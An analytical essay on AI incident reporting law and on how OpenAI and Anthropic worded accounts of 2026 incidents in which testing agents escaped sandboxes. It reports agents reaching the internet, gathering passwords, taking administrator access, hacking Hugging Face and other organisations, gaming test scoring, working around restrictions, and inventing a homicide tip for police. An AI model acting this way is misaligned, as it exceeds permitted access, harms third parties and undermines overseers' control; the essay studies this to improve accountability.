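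Near misses are difficult to include in reporting rules. The federal guidance defines a near miss as an occurrence that presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident, which could describe much ordinary testing. If thousands of agents have escaped test environments, a regulator could receive more reports than it can read, as some hospitals did. A sensible rule might require full reports only for near misses above a set severity and simple counts for the rest.

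Regulators would also have to decide what to count. Hoefer describes how a model that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. Regulators could count that as one incident or 20. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, along with how to distinguish a near miss from an incident.

Sidhu and colleagues also propose principles for monitoring and reporting, with a common template. They stress that monitoring should preserve the organisational context of a failure as well as the technical one. It should keep logs of what an agent did, and also records of design changes after release, documented safeguards, the risks the company assumed and who approved what. An investigator could then tell whether managers' choices contributed to the failure. Automatic monitoring can't replace people. In a study they cite of cloud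 services for generative AI, people reported 38.3% of the incidents.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends California's SB 53 as a first step that generates evidence for later laws, but adds that the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 serves that purpose poorly if it doesn't cover the best-known incident of its first year.

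Another option is to separate learning from enforcement, as the Institute of Medicine suggested for hospitals. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a NIST workshop, distinguishes the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments from formal notice to an authority. Engineers could describe a failure frankly in the exchange while lawyers drafted the formal notice. But developers might then share the useful details only with one another.

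### Candid reports as evidence in court

A company's lawyers may object to incident reports because plaintiffs and prosecutors will read them. Merken and Scarcella explain that if an AI system committed a crime, the Justice Department could argue that its developer had knowingly or recklessly allowed it. A report that a company restarted its tests after an alert would be strong evidence of what the company knew. A lawyer therefore has reason to delete that fact, even though it is the one other developers most need to avoid the same mistake.

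The fear is realistic. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by early October 2026, as OpenAI revealed more incidents, California's attorney general had subpoenaed it and the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly stepping up its own inquiry. The lawsuit followed in November. Silence would not necessarily have been safer. Hugging Face could itself have described the break-in, and GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents partly from breached companies, independent researchers and government evaluators. The Federal Trade Commission can also pursue a company for concealing known dangers.

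*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a safe harbour that would protect companies in a reporting scheme from legal liability arising from their participation. Developers would also pay a kind of bond before joining and get it back in instalments as long as they took part in good faith. The bond would give them a reason to keep reporting after they had secured the protection.

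How much a safe harbour harms the public depends on what it protects. If it cancels a company's liability for an incident, victims lose the right to compensation in exchange for the company's candour. If it only stops plaintiffs from using the report itself, as American law does with the NTSB's accident reports, victims can still sue and prove the facts from logs and testimony. SB 53's exemption from public records requests protects companies less than either, since it keeps reports from journalists but doesn't stop a prosecutor from demanding the company's own files.

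Near misses are the best place to try a safe harbour, because there is no victim to compensate and the regulator would often not hear of the event otherwise. A waiver for near misses would also resemble the one for pilots, which does not cover accidents. The waiver should exclude deliberate violations, or a company could loosen its safeguards on purpose and report each near miss to avoid a penalty.

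### Protection for staff who report

A safe harbour for the company does not protect its employees from retaliation. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. They must report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. According to the Assembly's analysis, late amendments removed contractors from this protection. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, describes critics' complaints that these changes left too few people eligible and weakened the safeguards.

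A dispute at OpenAI shows how much such limits can matter. At the start of October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

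Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak wrote that the company cited how he had communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Wang wrote that the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it. All three thought OpenAI was punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders.

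OpenAI denies this. It said the three had more than once broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, including continued work with outside evaluators.

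Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true, since a company can enforce a genuine rule selectively. What colleagues believe happened may affect future reporting more than what actually happened. The three warned of a chilling effect on remaining staff, and Wang described the message as "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". The three have an interest in presenting it that way, but evidence from hospitals and aviation suggests that people report less when they fear punishment or distrust whoever receives the report.

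A just culture allows an employer to punish deliberate violations, including deliberate misuse of confidential information. In this case, the company whose failure the researchers had investigated also decided whether they had committed a violation. Pilots can send reports to NASA, which doesn't employ them and can't suspend their licences. The nearest equivalent in California is the Office of Emergency Services, which accepts reports from the public as well as from developers. But its channel is for critical safety incidents, and an engineer who saw agents leaving each other secret messages before they had attacked anyone would probably have had only a near miss to report.

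## How AI developers describe their own failures

Few rules require AI developers to publish accounts of their failures, so most public descriptions come from the companies themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic each described the same events several times during 2026, as they learned more and wrote for different readers. Comparing those accounts shows what each wording conveyed and left out.

### What OpenAI's staff saw and decided

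OpenAI's fullest account of the Hugging Face break-in is the technical report it published on August 26, 2026. Most of the report concerns the agents, but it also records what employees noticed and what they did about it.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team noticed both |
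| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to an internal software service | After an alert, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 4–6 | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI's security staff found the administrator access, took the service offline and made repairs |
| July 7–8 | Got back onto the internet | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests |
| July 11–13 | Broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI had not yet noticed the break-in |
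| July 16–17 | Continued to work their way into OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was safe |
| July 19–25 | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI traced an alert to the agents, told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21, and stopped all use of the main model on July 25 |

Hugging Face's notice of July 16 did not mention OpenAI. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face attributed the break-in to an autonomous AI agent system and said that it did not know which model powered it. The company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not tell from its own records who had started the agents, so leaving out the actor was honest. Only OpenAI could supply the missing name, and it did so a day after it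 found the connection.

### From "security incident" to "misaligned"

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on social media, "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models." This wording leaves unclear whether OpenAI was attacked or its models attacked someone else. Fatimah (2026) quoted the statement for the broadcaster DW in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, and reported that OpenAI had said its models "went rogue". OpenAI's announcement does not contain the word "rogue", which critics dislike, but the company's careful wording did not keep it out of the headlines.

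OpenAI (2026) titled that announcement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The two companies were working together by then, and Hugging Face's chief executive contributed a friendly quotation. But the title does not mention that one company's models had broken into the other's systems, although the first paragraph does.

In its July announcement, OpenAI called its findings preliminary but was firm about the models' motives, writing that "all evidence suggests" they were "hyperfocused" on solving their test and had a "rather narrow testing goal". That claim most needed a caveat of its own. OpenAI's August post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), reports that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were gathering passwords and access for the group, while others called the activity unethical and refused to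 join in.

OpenAI also changed its description of the main model. On July 21, it called the model "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggests that customers would soon use it. A week later, OpenAI called it a research prototype that it had never intended to release. The change may simply be a correction, but it also made the incident seem more remote from OpenAI's products.

On August 26, OpenAI described the agents' actions in its technical report as "unintended" and "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations", and in its post as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". These descriptions seem to conflict, since the first presents the break-in as a result of pursuing the task and the second as a departure from it. They are consistent only if "goals" refers to what OpenAI wanted to measure, which was hacking skill, while the agents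 were trying to get a passing score by any means, a distinction OpenAI could have stated directly.

In September the company disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Calling behaviour "unexpected" is a claim about what the developer foresaw, which outsiders can rarely check. After the events of May and June, "unexpected" would also poorly describe another agent reaching the internet without permission.

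A label can also affect whether a company discloses an event. OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language wiki about coding, reportedly making more than 15,000 edits. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI chose not to disclose this because the "misalignment" was "similar to the ones we'd shared". That reasoning classifies events by how the model behaved. A researcher who already has several examples may learn little from one more, but the people who run the wiki had not been involved in any earlier incident and had their own reasons to want an explanation.

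### What each account says about OpenAI's decisions

OpenAI's three main accounts differ most in how they treat its own decisions.

| Decision | July announcement | August technical report | August post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the tests without the usual safeguards | "intentionally not enabled" | "certain safeguards disabled" | "we did not enable the same level of safeguards" |
| Advising on June 27 that the test could continue | Not mentioned | "the on-call response staff advised" | Not mentioned |
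| Restarting the tests in July | Not mentioned | "workloads resumed" | "we restarted cybersecurity evaluations" |
| Not acting sooner on early signals | Not mentioned | They "could have triggered an earlier response" | They "should have triggered an earlier response" |

OpenAI had linked its agents to the break-in only a day before the July announcement, so its writers may not have known about the advice or the restart. The updates OpenAI added on July 28 and 29 don't mention either.

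Each August document is more candid than the other on one point. The technical report includes the advice of June 27 and attributes it to a role, as a blameless postmortem would, but describes the restart as if the tests had resumed by themselves. In the post, OpenAI uses "we" to take responsibility for the restart, but the post's timeline goes from June 26 to July 4, omitting the advice. A reader needs both documents to learn that staff had two chances to stop.

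The change from "could" to "should" matters because "could" means only that an earlier response was possible, while "should" is an admission that the signals were good enough to act on. That is close to what a court would ask about foreseeability. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that outside lawyers were key partners in its response. Legal caution might explain the weaker verb, but two teams writing in a hurry could also have produced the difference by accident.

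The post quotes the agents' written reasoning more than a dozen times but never quotes the employees' reasoning. Readers can see an agent admit that an attack is "arguably unauthorized" and continue anyway, but they don't learn why someone decided on June 27 that the test did not have to stop. Perhaps the alert looked like a routine fault, or perhaps stopping would have delayed a release. Another developer would need to know which, because a confusing alert and a tight schedule have different remedies.

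OpenAI gives some evidence of how much its decisions mattered. After the break-in, it tested how often a model attacks the systems around it during hacking exercises. The instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT could make such attacks more than a hundred times less frequent. "Reduced safeguards" is a mild phrase for a difference of that size. OpenAI designed the test afterwards, though, so the same safeguards might have worked less well in July.

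OpenAI also disclosed that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Some tasks may have had no solution, and the agents rarely gave up. The people who chose the tasks did not intend this, but OpenAI can change the selection without first answering any question about what a model wants.

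OpenAI's post is vaguer about training. Agents had increasingly tried to cheat during a training run, and OpenAI wrote that this behaviour "was subsequently reinforced". The passive phrasing leaves out OpenAI's own role in designing the rewards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is clearer about the actor, reporting that OpenAI's training may have inadvertently reinforced the behaviour by rewarding models that used unintended methods.

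Another dispute is over how developers describe their remedies. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects to OpenAI describing measures such as monitoring as "reducing misalignment". Monitoring may stop a model from doing harm without changing what it tends to do. A customer who reads that OpenAI has reduced misalignment could reasonably think the model itself is safer.

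How severe an incident sounds can also depend on whose losses the developer describes. In the technical report's introduction, OpenAI wrote that the activity did not affect its customers' data or its products. But agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained what OpenAI called "limited internal data". The numbers are more useful than the word "limited", because a security team can compare them with its own systems.

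### An outside inquiry with limits

METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour, but not OpenAI's safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation. They published their findings on the same day as OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but accepted free use of its models worth roughly $400,000. It also reports that OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets.

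METR also revised the "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" of its text after feedback from OpenAI. It stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the text said so. Still, the company under investigation had some influence over the report's tone. Accident investigators also show drafts to manufacturers, but they have legal powers and don't need a manufacturer's permission to investigate the next crash.

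The wording that remained is blunter than OpenAI's. METR calls the event a "hack" and an "attack", and counts about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. METR also corrected OpenAI's July account of the motive, which said that the models broke in to get solutions to the test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked. OpenAI's own post also says that most of the agents already had the answer they needed but mistakenly believed it would not be enough. A company that read only the July account might have secured its test answers and assumed that this solved the problem.

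OpenAI set the inquiry period as June 26 to July 13, which includes both the advice not to stop and the restart. METR was there to study model behaviour, so its report adds far more about the agents during those weeks than about the staff.

### Anthropic changes its explanation

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. On July 30, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes how a Claude model reached the internet and "gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three different organizations". PBS's headline was *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. "Hacked" is easier to understand than Anthropic's wording, but both versions make the model the actor and show that the victims were real.

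The July text was less direct about who had left the internet connection open. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. The text referred to a "third-party evaluation environment", meaning a test that an outside company had built. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) quotes a spokesperson for that company, Irregular, who said its own investigation was continuing and praised Anthropic's "collaboration and transparency". *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published a month later, gave the cause as "a misconfiguration". A reader can't tell from either phrase whether the person who configured the system worked for Anthropic or Irregular, or which company should have checked it.

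In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the model. It believed Claude had attacked real targets because it thought they were part of the exercise. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned clients not to rely too much on this explanation. Its *What Anthropic's July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents* points out that a business using agents faces the same practical question whether the cause was the test design, a supplier's settings, the model or all three.

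Anthropic withdrew its explanation on September 9. It now attributed the incidents partly to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies what it is doing, and to "recklessness", a willingness to pursue its task even when doing so could cause harm. The company conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on the model's statements about its beliefs.

The change rested on experiments in which researchers restarted the most worrying run, by the model Claude Mythos 5, from different points and altered the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the target was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, which Anthropic used only for research, had originally halted its attack after identifying its target as real. It continued in most of the reruns,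 so the company suspected that the original outcome had been lucky.

These results complicate the case against blaming models. Calling the incidents operational failures had directed attention to the people who set up the tests, which is where critics of the word "misaligned" want investigators to start. But Anthropic learned by studying the model that this description was incomplete. The September report still includes the operational cause. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and it states that none of the instructions specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

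"Recklessness" is still an awkward choice of word. In a just culture, a pilot or nurse whose conduct is judged reckless can lose protection from discipline. Nobody can discipline a model, and Anthropic defined the term as a tendency in behaviour. But a reader who knows the word from law may conclude that the model is the guilty party and stop looking for the people who left the connection open.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) uses a third label, "unsanctioned". It applies the label to actions that Claude Mythos 5 took in 9 of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The actions affected real people and organisations, and Anthropic explains that they went beyond the intended scope of the test. "Unsanctioned" is more informative than "unintended" if someone wrote the scope down, because an investigator can then compare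 an action with a list of permissions. In the same paragraph as the model's actions, Anthropic also reports the decision to allow internet access, which was "deliberately enabled". This was standard practice in the institute's hacking tests at the time but no longer is.

### Questions about who knew

Members of Congress wanted to know more about the people involved. Casar (2026), a member of the House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive on September 2 to complain that the company had not fully answered most of the questions in an earlier letter. Several concerned who knew what:

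- Did anyone at Anthropic or Irregular notice unusual activity in the tests, such as unexpected network traffic, before July 23?
- Did anyone keep network logs, and whose job was it to review them?
- Had anyone inside or outside the company warned that such an incident could happen?
- When did Anthropic's rules require staff to tell company leaders, the people affected and the government?

These questions would be useful for any incident report. They cover roles, records and dates, so people can answer them honestly without accusing anyone. If the answer to the second question is that nobody was assigned to review the logs, the remedy is to assign someone.

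Casar also noted that the earliest of the three incidents had gone undetected for about three months and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement. He saw no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

He also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that there had been only three incidents. A week later, the September report disclosed a fourth, from January. Anthropic had missed it in July because its search of about 141,000 records had overlooked a set of tests with internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. "We found three incidents" had been true in July, but readers could easily have taken it to mean that only three had occurred.

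The September report also included results from the follow-up experiments Casar had requested. After its summary, however, Anthropic focused on "the alignment layer", so the report is mainly about the model and less about who was watching the network. Anthropic did give METR broader terms than OpenAI had. METR would have eight weeks, with an option to extend, and could interview employees, whom Anthropic would allow to share confidential information. METR could get answers to some of Casar's questions if it asks them in those interviews.

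### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's next report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), came out on October 9 and had the mildest title of the series. It sorts the events into four categories, and Claude is the actor in each. The most widely reported case best fits the category "Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". The Philadelphia police called the same event a "false homicide tip", according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

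On July 18 Anthropic was running a test in which a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invented and carried out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a form for tips about an unsolved killing. The model submitted a tip saying that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The police later found that their system had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

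Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that, although it had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". This candid admission makes "unintended" a less satisfactory label. Anthropic did not intend a false tip, but it did intend the model to carry out tasks on strangers' live websites, and filling in a form is an ordinary task of that kind.

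Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour in the report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. The tip fits that explanation poorly, because the instructions placed no restriction on forms. It is also unclear whether the tip would be a "control incident" under the federal guidance, which uses the term only when an agent breaks limits set by its operator.

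The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", an objection that the label does not cover. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and notified the police on October 7. The company therefore took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to report it. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that police officials later met company representatives.

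Anthropic judged that the cases in its October report had "minimal real-world impact". That seems right for the tip, since no detective spent time on it. But this was due more to the police department's spam filter than to any safeguard at Anthropic, and the filter might not have caught the next one. Anthropic was describing the harm that occurred, but the police had in mind the harm such a tip could do when they reminded companies that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators".

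Anthropic did not name the organisations affected, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons to omit a victim's name, but they don't apply to the company's own decisions. Anthropic did report one of its corrective measures plainly, saying that it had turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

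### Three versions of the police tip

The public facts are sufficient to write the event in three ways. This version has no actor:

> A police website received a false homicide tip during an AI test on July 18.

It is accurate and in the active voice, but it could describe a test by any company. The next version makes the model the actor:

> During a test on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a witness account and submitted it to the Philadelphia police as a homicide tip.

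The last version includes the model's act, the safeguards that failed and the role responsible for the test, without naming an employee:

During an Anthropic test on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a witness account and submitted it to the Philadelphia police as a homicide tip. The team responsible for the test had sent the model to randomly chosen live web pages. The model's instructions prohibited destructive submissions but did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic's monitoring missed the tip. The company found it in its logs on September 28 and told the police on October 7.

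| Reader | No actor | Model as actor | Act, safeguards and role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | A test reached a live website | This model will invent testimony to complete a form | The instructions need a rule about forms, and the monitoring needs to detect submissions |
| Regulator | Something happened on July 18 | Which company's model was involved | Which team to question, and how long detection and notification took |
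| Police | One tip from that day is false | Where the tip came from | Why they heard about it so late, and whom to ask about other tips |

An engineer who reads only the version with the model as actor will probably try to train the model not to invent testimony. That is worth doing, but the next model to run the same test could still book a hotel room or send a complaint to a stranger. An engineer who reads only the version about the instructions might add a rule about forms, but the model would still make up witness accounts when a page prompts for them. The longest version gives both facts, so an engineer can fix both problems without guessing.

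A regulator reading the version with the model as actor can't tell whether Claude disobeyed its instructions. The longest version answers that as far as the public facts allow. It doesn't explain the nine days between discovery and notification, but it gives both dates, so a regulator would know to ask about the gap. Adding an employee's name would not help, because the regulator can request it from the company and an engineer elsewhere has no use for it.

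A practical objection is that this wording is too long, since few people read past a headline. A shorter sentence can keep most of the benefit: "Anthropic's test instructions allowed Claude to submit forms on live websites, and it sent the police an invented homicide tip." This version leaves out the delay, which mattered most to the police, so a notice to them would also need the dates.

Nobody outside Anthropic could have written the longest version without the company's help, because the police had the tip and its date, but only Anthropic knew what it had left out of its instructions. If its lawyers had removed the clause disclosing that omission from the October report, the most accurate public account would have been the one that mentions only the model.
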